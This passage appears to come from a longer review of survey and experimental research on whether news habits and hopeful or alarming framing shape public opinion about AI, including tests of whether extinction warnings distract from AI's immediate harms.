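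## Whether news habits predict opinions about AI

Americans who follow technology news tend to support AI slightly more than others do, but that does not show the news persuaded them. The best panel surveys have found that news habits predict small differences in opinion or none. The researchers asked about AI in general, AI scientists or particular products, so their results are only indirect evidence about opinions of superintelligence.

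### Why one survey proves little

*Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* (2026), a survey of 981 American adults, found that people who used more social media or more liberal news media had more positive opinions of AI. People's opinions could be shaping their habits, rather than the reverse. A worried person, for instance, may look for articles about danger.

Confounding is a separate problem, in which a third factor influences both news habits and opinions about AI. Suppose graduates are more likely than non-graduates to support AI and to follow technology news. In a survey, people who follow technology news would then be more likely to support AI, even if the news had no effect on anyone.

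| | Follow technology news | Do not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who support AI | 42 of 70 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Non-graduates who support AI | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Everyone who supports AI | 48 of 90 (53%) | 42 of 110 (38%) |

The bottom row shows a gap of 15 points, even though following the news makes no difference within either group. Researchers can remove this gap by comparing graduates only with graduates. Regression does the same for many characteristics at once, but only those the survey measured.

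Researchers have a harder time deciding whether to adjust for trust. In the *Ingredients* survey, trust predicted opinions of AI better than media use did, and *In AI We Trust* (Yang, Krause and colleagues, 2024) also found that people with more trust in those who manage AI support it more. A trusting person may be readier to believe both journalists and AI companies, in which case researchers should adjust for trust. But news may also create trust, and then the adjustment would hide part of the effect of news on opinion. Researchers cannot determine which explanation is right from a single survey.

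Reviewers sometimes overlook these limits. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a 2024 American survey by Nah and colleagues as showing that AI news use could "generate" trust and fear at the same time. The survey is good evidence that people who read about AI can feel both at once, but not that the news causes these feelings, as "generate" implies.

### The same Americans, twice in 2020

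For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) had the research centre NORC interview a representative sample of 1,936 adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. In March, people reported how often they followed technology news, watched science fiction, and talked about new technology with family, friends or colleagues. The four possible answers ranged from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. In both interviews, they also said whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a support score from 0 to 4.

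In the March interview, respondents also said what first came to mind about AI. Forty-eight percent gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". The Pandora's box frame was used by 13 percent and the social progress frame by 9 percent, while 11 percent mentioned science fiction. Only 56 people, about 3 percent, brought up AI taking over or ending the world.

The public's answers did not match the balance of frames in the news. Brewer and colleagues checked 114 news stories from the same months and found the social progress frame in 55 percent and the Pandora's box frame in 33 percent. The comparison is rough, because many respondents typed a single word, while a news story can contain several frames. Still, it is some evidence that people don't simply repeat what the news emphasises.

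People who followed technology news were more likely to mention either frame. Each step up the four-point scale was associated with 27 percent higher odds of mentioning social progress and 34 percent higher odds of mentioning Pandora's box. Those who mentioned progress supported AI more than average, and those who mentioned Pandora's box supported it less. The researchers could not tell whether these thoughts were reasons for people's opinions or justifications added afterwards.

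The second interview provided a stronger test. Among people with the same March score and similar backgrounds, those who followed technology news nearly every day scored about 0.3 points higher in the autumn than those who seldom followed it. Neither science fiction viewing nor discussion predicted a change by itself.

### Science fiction and conversation

Science fiction mattered only in combination with other habits. The table gives the autumn scores that the researchers' model predicts for people at the two ends of each scale.

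| Group | Habit compared | Score if rare | Score if frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom follow technology news | Watching science fiction | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Often follow technology news | Watching science fiction | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom follow technology news | Discussing technology | 2.39 | 2.28 |
| Often follow technology news | Discussing technology | 2.36 | 2.70 |
| Seldom watch science fiction | Discussing technology | 2.59 | 2.48 |
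| Often watch science fiction | Discussing technology | 2.65 | 1.77 |

Science fiction fans who often discussed technology are the only group below 2, the middle of the scale. Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing machines are more interesting to talk about than helpful ones, so talking about films strengthens the fear. They also suggest that hopeful news coverage persuades fans that the menacing machines are exaggerated. Both ideas are plausible, but the survey did not record which films people watched or what they said about them. Together, the three combinations explained less than 1 percent of the differences in people's autumn scores, so the large gap in the last row reflects a few unusual people more than the public.

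### What a second interview leaves open

An opinion someone forms in September cannot have caused their reading habits in March. Comparing people with the same March score also removes much of the initial difference between groups, but not all of it. Suppose technology-news readers usually score 2.8 and other people usually score 2.4, and one person from each group happens to score 2.6 in March. The reader was unusually sceptical that week and the other person unusually hopeful. By September both will probably drift back towards their usual scores. The regression will then show a gap between them, though neither has really changed their mind.

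The published results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. In March, each step on the news scale went with 0.11 points more support, and the scale has three steps from bottom to top. A one-point difference in March scores predicted a difference of 0.48 points in the autumn. If the gap between readers and non-readers had stayed exactly the same, the regression would still have found a difference of about

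3 × 0.11 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.17 points

That is more than half of the 0.3 points. The estimate is rough because the March figure comes from a larger group and a slightly different model. It suggests that readers moved further towards AI than other people, but by closer to an eighth of a point than a third.

Something other than news could also have caused that change. The first interviews took place as the COVID-19 pandemic was spreading, and people interested in technology may have become more hopeful about it that year for other reasons. The survey also asked about technology news in general, so someone who read only phone reviews could have had the same score as someone who read about AI every day.

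Results for social media are mixed. *Social Media Use and Attitudes toward AI*, a two-wave survey of 5,110 Americans, found that social media use predicted more positive attitudes towards algorithms, facial recognition and driverless cars. Brewer and colleagues found no such link when they asked whether people learned about technology from social media. The two studies measured different things, since many people use social media every day without reading about technology there.

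### Media use and trust in AI scientists

For *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed a national probability panel of Americans. In March 2023 they asked panel members which media they used, and in February 2024 and February 2025 they asked what members thought of AI scientists and their work. On a five-point scale, respondents rated 13 statements about credibility, bias, caution, benefits and willingness to correct mistakes.

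AI scientists were rated lower than scientists in general, averaging 2.97 for trustworthiness in 2025, compared with 3.56. They scored lowest on avoiding unintended consequences, at 2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025. Of the study's measures, this is the closest to Vinge's fear of losing control, though respondents could equally have been thinking of lost jobs or fake videos.

The next table shows how media use in 2023 predicted overall ratings of AI scientists, after adjusting for political ideology and use of the other kinds of media. A positive number means heavier users gave better ratings.

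| Media used in March 2023 | Ratings in 2024 | Ratings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrist news | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Social media | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Christian media | +0.06 | No clear link |
| Fox News | −0.04 | No clear link |
| Alternative-health media | −0.08 | No clear link |
| Far-right, liberal or science media | No clear link | No clear link |

Media use and ideology together explained 16.5 percent of the differences in people's ratings in 2024 but only 6.7 percent in 2025. For climate science the figure was 49 percent. The age of the media data, which were almost two years old by the last survey, may explain part of the drop. It is probably not the main reason, because the same data predicted views of science in general slightly better in 2025 than in 2024. People may have begun to judge AI by using it themselves, although the study did not test this.

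Average ratings of AI scientists did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as more Americans used AI. Walter and colleagues conclude that the distrust is more than a brief panic about a new technology. They note that public concern is consistent with the media's growing attention to AI's dangers, but they leave open whether media exposure causes it. People in their study who used more centrist news had better opinions of AI scientists, which is a reason for caution about that explanation. The study measured media habits before opinions, but it did not adjust for what people had thought of AI scientists before 2023, so the opinions may have formed before the habits.

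### Matching articles to readers

For *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) analyzed the content of 2,056 Dutch news articles from January to October 2023 that mentioned ChatGPT, and surveyed a panel of Dutch adults about the chatbot four times over the same months. The survey analysis included 1,212 people in the first round and 750 in the last.

The researchers estimated each person's exposure by multiplying the number of days a week they used a news outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the previous four weeks, then adding up the results for all outlets. Someone who read one newspaper five days a week and another once a week would score 140 if the first had published 20 articles and the second 40 (5 × 20 + 1 × 40). To estimate exposure to good or bad news, the researchers also multiplied each outlet's figure by the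 average tone of its coverage, using software that rated every sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative.

Awareness of ChatGPT rose from 56 percent in the first of these surveys to 88 percent in the last, and exposure helped predict who learned about it. For an otherwise average person who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, the model's estimated chance of learning about it by the next survey was 45 percent with fairly low exposure and 54 percent with fairly high exposure.

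People whose usual outlets were more negative about ChatGPT did not become more likely to think it would make society worse, and their outlets' language did not predict how large an effect they expected it to have. This fits the distinction between agenda-setting and framing, since the news seems to have brought ChatGPT to people's attention without determining what they thought of it.

The result does not rule out an effect on opinions. The tone of coverage hardly changed during those ten months, so the study could not test what happens when the news suddenly becomes alarming. The search also excluded any warning about AI that did not mention ChatGPT. Someone who reads a newspaper daily for the football gets the same exposure score as someone who reads all its technology stories. Dubèl and colleagues recommend tracking which articles people actually read.

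### Did the news move the polls in September 2026?

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll conducted for the *Economist* on 18–21 September 2026, appeared as AI company leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown. The timing alone is weak evidence that coverage of their warnings frightened people.

Other events could also have affected opinions about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported for the Associated Press that President Trump was opposing a slowdown and that data centres had become prominent in major midterm races. Voters could have heard about data centres from a candidate or seen one being built nearby. Some people's views of AI may also have followed their views of Trump, and 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of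 the issue. In the YouGov poll, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Public opinion could also influence coverage, with journalists writing more about AI because their readers were already worried.

Differences in polls' answer options also matter. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 37 percent chose the middle answer in a recent Pew survey, so concern could seem to rise just because the next poll did not offer that option.

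Better evidence would come from asking the same people the same questions several times before and after a burst of coverage, and recording, with their permission, which articles they open. If concern rose from 40 to 52 percent among people who read the alarming articles and from 38 to 47 percent among people who didn't, reading them might account for about 3 points, the difference between a 12-point rise and a 9-point rise. This estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more believable if their opinions had moved together for months beforehand. The estimate could also be too low if readers told friends in the other group what they had read.

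The most convincing comparison would use an accident that determines who sees the coverage, such as a technical fault that locks half of a news site's subscribers out for a week. Such accidents are rare, so researchers who want to know how an article affects its readers usually have to choose at random who reads it.

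## Experiments with hopeful and alarming articles

Researchers can test whether a news story changes opinions about AI by giving different versions of it to randomly chosen groups. In most of these experiments, people who read about AI's benefits viewed it more favourably afterwards than people who read about its dangers. The gap ranges from almost nothing to a quarter of the answer scale. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with a story about the singularity.

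### What random assignment isolates

Suppose 1,000 people join a study and 400 of them already distrust AI. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether each person reads a hopeful or an alarming article, about 200 of the distrustful people will read each. The coin toss also splits graduates, science fiction fans and keen newspaper readers roughly evenly, along with people who have traits nobody thought to measure. If 50 percent of those who read the hopeful article then support AI, compared with 40 percent of those who read the alarming one, the articles probably caused the difference. With 500 people in each group, luck alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points.

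This method measures the effect of a whole article, which may differ from the effect of its frame. The two invented stories about Larkfield's AI system share a central fact, but one mentions sick patients and the other rival firms. An experiment with those stories would measure the effect of different information as well as different emphasis. Nearly all the experiments on AI have this problem, because their hopeful and alarming versions contain different claims.

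Researchers also need a control group that reads neither the hopeful nor the alarming article. Without one, they can measure the difference in opinion between the two groups of readers but cannot tell which group's opinions changed.

### One sentence and a picture

The March 2020 national survey that asked Americans about their news habits also contained an experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021). All 1,936 participants received a short definition of AI. Some then read a sentence about AI improving lives and solving many of the world's problems (the social progress frame). Others read one about AI bringing many dangers that "could spell the end of humanity" (the Pandora's box frame). The rest read both sentences or neither. Everyone then answered the survey's questions about support for AI, scored from 0 to 4.

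| Sentence | Average support |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

The hopeful sentence raised support by 0.09 points and the alarming one lowered it by 0.09. Either change could easily be due to chance. The 0.18-point difference between the two sentences probably was not, but it is small, about a sixth of the typical spread in people's answers.

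The control group may not have been entirely neutral, because everyone read Monmouth University's description of AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may already make readers think of a hostile machine.

Bingaman and colleagues also showed most participants pictures. Some saw an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, some saw friendly personal robots, and some saw the Terminator and Ultron, a murderous robot from the *Avengers* films. The pictures had no clear effect alone, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the speaker and Siri logo, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the alarming sentence with the film robots.

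That gap of about half a point probably overstates the real difference. The experiment had sixteen combinations of text and picture, with about 120 people in each. Even if neither the text nor the pictures had any effect, chance would typically put the highest and lowest groups about 0.3 points apart. The extremes were the two combinations in which text and picture matched best, as earlier research on other subjects would suggest, which is some reassurance that the gap is not all chance. A magazine editor who illustrates a warning about AI with a Terminator may strengthen it a little.

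### From one sentence to a full article

A longer text does not necessarily have a larger effect. In March 2018, Obozintsev asked 176 students at an American university to each read one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises human emotions. In the hopeful version, the software helped doctors and nutritionists. In the alarming version, insurers used it to raise fees for customers who seemed depressed, and employers used it to catch bored staff. A mixed version contained both sets of passages, and the control version had only the introduction.

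Students who read the mixed version reported more hope and enthusiasm than those who read a one-sided version. The frames had no other detectable effect, including on how safe students thought AI was or whether they worried it might threaten humanity's existence. Obozintsev suggests that the mixed article was more believable because it admitted the dangers students already had in mind. This is reasonable, but the thesis contains more than thirty statistical tests of the frames, and at the usual threshold one or two would look significant by chance.

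The null results are weak evidence too. Each version had only about 44 readers, and a comparison between two groups of that size would miss an effect as small as Bingaman's almost nine times in ten. Obozintsev also did not check whether the students had read the article. The alarming version was about privacy and snooping employers, a mild form of the Pandora's box frame. Many students already associated AI with something more frightening. When asked what came to mind when they heard about AI, they gave answers such as "Robot apocalypse" whichever version they had read.

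A national American experiment in May 2024 had a much larger sample and produced clearer results. All participants read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group of 1,330 people read nothing more, while 829 people read a hopeful mock news article and 877 read an alarming one. Both articles were a little over 400 words and covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. In the hopeful article, for example, AI gave students personalised lessons, while in the alarming one students might never learn to write properly. The table shows how far each article's readers differed from the control group on seven-point scales.

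| Question | Hopeful article | Alarming article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effects on jobs, health care and daily life be good? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Should AI development continue? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Is federal regulation important? | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand future problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

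The alarming article had two to three times as much effect as the hopeful one on the first three questions. It also slightly lowered people's faith that science solves more problems than it creates. The alarming article may have made better arguments, so this does not prove that alarm is naturally more persuasive than hope.

The comparison between the two articles is more reliable than the comparisons with the control group. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This rule applied to both article groups but not to the control group, which had no article to read. The article groups were therefore left with more patient people on average, who may have had different opinions to begin with.

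### Progress and risk in Germany

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) examines trust in AI as a source of scientific information. In the first of two German experiments, run in August 2025, 862 adults read an article about a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors had. One version emphasised the benefits, and the other uncertainty, harm and the question of who would be accountable. The researchers also varied whether the article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way.

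The main published result is that the progress version raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. However, this figure applies only to readers who got neither description of the chatbot. For the others, the researchers' statistical model includes adjustments that nearly cancel it:

- warm chatbot: 0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03 points
- precise chatbot: 0.43 − 0.48 = −0.05 points

The average over all three is only about 0.14 points. The researchers suggest that a description of the chatbot reassured people who had read about risks, while people who had read about progress did not need reassurance. If so, framing may matter most when an article gives readers little else to judge by.

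In the second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then chatted with a bot about devices that connect brains to computers. The article had no clear effect on how much they trusted the bot. Readers of the hopeful article were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the bot more, but the researchers estimated that the hopeful article raised trust by only about 0.05 points through reducing fear. They could not assign fear at random, so fearful participants may have differed in other ways.

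Neither experiment had a group that read an article without a frame, and nor did a German experiment on factory robots, reported in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026). The researchers gave 1,150 people a positive or negative mock newspaper article about robots that work alongside people, focusing on safety, job security or workers' autonomy. The articles changed how people rated the robots' risks, benefits and overall value.

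The articles also changed how people combined their ratings of risks and benefits. Readers of the positive article gave the benefits about the same weight however risky they thought the robots were. Among readers of the negative article, those who saw a high risk gave the benefits less weight. If the same happens with superintelligence, people might give less weight to a promised cure for cancer after reading a frightening story, without doubting that AI could find one. This is speculation, since people have far more experience with factory machinery than with superintelligence.

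### Alarming AI news and trust in journalism

Warning about AI may also affect journalists' own reputation. Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, expected such warnings to improve it. They reasoned that people who learn how easily AI can produce convincing falsehoods will become unsure what is true and turn to journalists, who check their facts.

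In June 2023 they tested this on 658 Dutch adults. Five groups read an article about generative AI and disinformation, made to look like a story from the popular news site Nu.nl. Depending on the group, the article was neutral, alarmist, reassuring, or focused on what society might gain or lose. A control group read about older workers in the labour market.

The result was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. On a seven-point scale, trust in journalism was 0.44 points lower among readers of the alarmist article than in the control group, and 0.35 points lower among those who read about losses. The articles did not make people less certain about whether news pictures were real, and had no clear effect on cynicism about journalism or on how much journalistic news people planned to read.

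This is useful but fairly weak evidence that alarming coverage damages trust. The researchers made thirty comparisons, testing five articles against the control group on six outcomes, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. Both significant differences involved negative articles and the same outcome, which supports the result. But readers of the alarmist article did not differ significantly from readers of the neutral article about AI, so the subject may have lowered trust as much as the tone did. Unlike an article about superintelligence, an article about fake news also gives people a direct reason to doubt what they read.

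*The hype effect* randomly assigned 622 Americans to watch one of ten video segments about AI in self-driving cars or finance. The segments varied in how much they exaggerated, whether they showed a good or bad outcome, and who had produced them. Exaggeration and outcome had limited direct effects on how credible viewers found the scientists. Anxious viewers rated scientists, journalists and news sources as less credible, but people who become anxious easily may also be less trusting to begin with.

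### Explaining AI and describing it as a person

Some researchers have tested messages that are neither hopeful nor alarming. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on wording, wants people to see AI as a product of human choices. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three survey experiments conducted with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants answered questions either after reading a short message, usually about biased data, corporate power or the people who build AI, or without reading one.

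The effects were small. One message described how people choose the data, design the program and interpret the results. Its two versions lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4 and 6 percent, compared with the control group. Even these figures may be too high, because the institute tested 32 messages and published figures for the ones that supported its recommendations. Selecting the best results from a long list tends to favor those inflated by chance.

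The FrameWorks Institute's most relevant finding for superintelligence comes from interviews and focus groups. It reports that participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over" seemed reassured when they read that AI is not conscious. These conversations had no control group, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments. The reassurance also does not answer Bostrom's argument, because a machine could turn the world into a paperclip factory without being conscious.

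Critics often blame journalists for describing AI as if it were a person, a habit that Bunz and Braghieri documented in medical news. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this wording changes readers' views of AI. Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages explaining language models or recommendation systems. Half the packets contained human-like wording, such as a remark that nobody fully understands how the models "think". In the others, the researchers replaced this wording with plainer descriptions of the models' mechanisms.

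The wording had little or no immediate effect on opinions, including on whether people might lose control of AI. To check that one sitting could change opinions, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a packet called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. One writer warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. This packet changed readers' views substantially, and they also used more human-like terms when they described a chatbot in their own words.

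These results suggest that an article's claims matter much more than whether its verbs make AI sound human. Of the texts in these experiments, the Doomsday packet is the closest to a long news story about superintelligence, but it combined several dangers, so its effect can't be traced to any one of them. Participants also had to pass a reading test and spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, far more attention than most people give a news story.

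### Why the results differ

The table compares the effects of hopeful and alarming texts in four experiments. It gives the gap between the two groups of readers as a percentage of the full answer scale, so 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 4 becomes 4.5 percent. Brodeur and colleagues appear twice because they asked about both beliefs and policy. Their experiment, on AI and the environment, also tested whether the messenger mattered.

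| Experiment | Text | Question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | One sentence | Support for AI | 4.5% |
| US national experiment, May 2024 | Just over 400 words | Support for AI development | 15% |
| Silva Luna and colleagues, first experiment | Short news article | Trust in AI | 2% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Short text on AI and the environment | AI's effect on the environment | 25% |
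| Brodeur and colleagues | The same text | Support for regulating AI companies | 5% |

The last two rows come from the same people reading the same texts, so neither the sample nor the wording can explain the difference. Readers could apply the texts' facts about energy use directly to a question about the environment. To change their minds about regulation, they also had to decide that government should act on the problem, which depends on their politics and their trust in officials. A headline about how strongly framing affects opinion could therefore be accurate for one question but misleading for the other.

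Length and detail probably explain much of the difference between the first two rows. Bingaman and colleagues suspected that their single sentences were too weak, while the May 2024 articles gave readers several concrete reasons to change their minds. Length may not explain all of the difference, because the experiments took place four years apart, one before and one after ChatGPT made AI familiar.

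The choice of comparison can double an article's apparent effect. If a hopeful article raises support by three points and an alarming one lowers it by three, comparing them gives a difference of six points, while comparing either with no article gives three. Outside experiments, readers seldom choose between a purely hopeful article and a purely alarming one, so the comparison with no article is often more relevant to them.

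People's existing opinions limit the effect any article can have. In the first German experiment, people who scored one point higher on a seven-point index of attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it reported 0.76 points more trust on average, a much larger difference than the frame produced. This is partly true by definition, because the index includes attitudes to AI. But the frame affected people with high scores no less than others, so knowing about AI did not seem to protect them from its influence.

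A result from students at one university may not apply to a whole country, because students may know more about AI than the public or have unusual worries. In Obozintsev's study, though, the small number of participants explains the null results better than the use of students does.

An alarming text can also affect opinions on subjects it does not cover. People who read Brodeur and colleagues' negative message about energy use became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. The positive message had no such effect. Both messages made people rate themselves as less informed about AI and the environment, perhaps because they discovered how much they had not known.

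### Mixed messages, memory and behaviour

Many real articles contain both hope and alarm, but few experiments on AI include a mixed version, and their results are unclear. In Bingaman's experiment, people who read both sentences did not differ significantly from any other group. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) included competing interpretations in an experiment with tweets about AI image generators, but whether software makes real art is a very different question from whether humans will survive.

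All these researchers measured opinions in the same session as the reading, so their experiments don't show how long the effects last. Bingaman's team could have checked, because NORC interviewed many of the same people again that autumn, but the published experiment covers only the immediate effect. The effect of reading one article may fade within days, though repeated warnings may add up.

Experiments also make people read articles they might otherwise skip. Some participants barely concentrate even when they are paid. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed about three-quarters of the participants in each experiment, so they loosened it before analysing the data. Careless answers usually make real effects look smaller, but participants who guess a study's purpose and try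 to be helpful can make them look larger.

These researchers asked about intentions at most, and the results were mixed. None observed whether people voted differently, wrote to a politician or stopped using AI. Brodeur and colleagues' negative message reduced how much people expected to use AI, but it did not clearly reduce their willingness to pay for a chatbot. The positive message increased that willingness without changing how much they expected to use AI.

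### No test of a singularity story

No published experiment appears to have used a singularity story or a profile of Kurzweil. The closest substitutes are Bingaman's sentence about the end of humanity and Hou's Doomsday packet, but neither resembles the articles in *Time* or *Rolling Stone*. Those articles combine hope and danger with a precise date, Kurzweil's dead father and the 150 pills Kurzweil takes a day, which readers might remember instead of the forecast.

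Researchers could test such a profile by changing one part of it at a time. One group could read about Kurzweil's prediction for 2045, while another read the same article with Peter Norvig's objection added, that faster processors do not directly help anyone simulate a brain. A control group could read a profile of an inventor who doesn't work on AI. The researchers would then ask all three groups when they expected superhuman AI, whether they thought it would be good for people and how sure they were, then repeat the questions a month later.

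## Experiments with warnings of human extinction

Many critics of extinction warnings worry less that the warnings cause fear than that they draw attention away from AI's immediate harms, meaning those it does now or soon, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. In 2024 two political scientists tested it on 10,800 people. Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them take immediate harms less seriously. This is good evidence about individual readers, but many critics are at least as worried that the warnings distract governments and newsrooms.

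### Who thinks extinction talk is a distraction

The best-known version of the claim is a 2023 *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). They compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

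The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, made a similar argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The real harms they listed include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They accused company laboratories of publishing poor research that steers regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". They said one result was the voluntary safety commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they called toothless.

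Part of their case was that chatbots cannot reason, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that part outdated. The rest of their case does not depend on it, because a company could use a real future danger to avoid questions about a present one. Bender was still accusing companies of this in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender's remark to the BBC that the companies are saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers.

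In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and fellow ethicists criticize both the people who predict disaster and the reporters who invite those predictions.

The idea that superintelligence distracts from other AI topics is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 academics in the summer of 2020. They disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the subject drew attention away from AI's opportunities and from a wider range of voices. One said that vivid thought experiments in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. This is a plausible explanation of why reporters like the subject, but the interviews only show what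 experts believe about the public, and those beliefs may be wrong.

### Two replies

Price, who co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, answers *Nature* with the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price thinks people should accept no more risk than that from a technology that could kill everyone, so they need to be extremely confident that the danger is not real before they dismiss it.

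One objection to this rule is that it would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a tiny chance of catastrophe. Price replies that experts give much higher probabilities for AI. His argument works well against people who dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show that the warnings leave enough attention for other problems. An editor could agree that extinction deserves serious work and still think it gets too many headlines. Price responds by asking why people should not care about both.

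In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the claim about attention into four effects that extinction talk supposedly has, and respond to each one.

| Supposed effect | Their reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates | Tobacco and energy executives did the same while playing risks down |
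| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies also react to present problems, as when Google suspended Gemini's image generator over inaccurate and biased pictures |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They add that even if all four effects were real, they would not necessarily cause distraction, because concern about one danger can increase concern about another. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data might reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent extinction.

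These examples show that extinction warnings have not pushed immediate harms off the agenda altogether, though California might have passed more deepfake laws without those warnings. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested whether extinction stories crowd out readers' other worries. The researchers, both at the University of Zurich, preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

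| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 February | 3,000 Americans |
| Second | 21 May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| Third | 13 June | 4,800 Americans |

Each experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines each, with short opening texts. The first group's headlines were about existential risks, the second's about immediate harms and the third's about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

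Participants then rated various outcomes of AI. In the first experiment they rated AI's *capability*, or how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately about *likelihood*, whether the outcome would occur within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it did. The third experiment included all three questions.

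The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment, or 7 percent of the scale's range, and 0.25 points in the third, or about 6 percent.

In the third experiment, participants also answered the capability question on a scale from 1 to 10. This time the rise was 0.31 points, only about 3 percent of the range, with a p-value of 0.04. If the headlines had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about once in 25 experiments. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so a few results would probably fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck alone. After they corrected for the number of tests, the p-value rose to 0.25, which is weak evidence of an effect.

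### One sign of distraction

If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The next table gives the results, with likelihood and impact rated on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change in points | Change as share of range | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | +4.5% | Below 0.01 |
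| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | +3.0% | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | +1.6% | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | +0.36 | +4.0% | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | +0.07 | +0.8% | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | −0.42 | −4.7% | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | +0.11 | +1.2% | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The other is a fall of 0.42 points in the impact of immediate harms. Its corrected p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is some evidence of distraction, but not proof.

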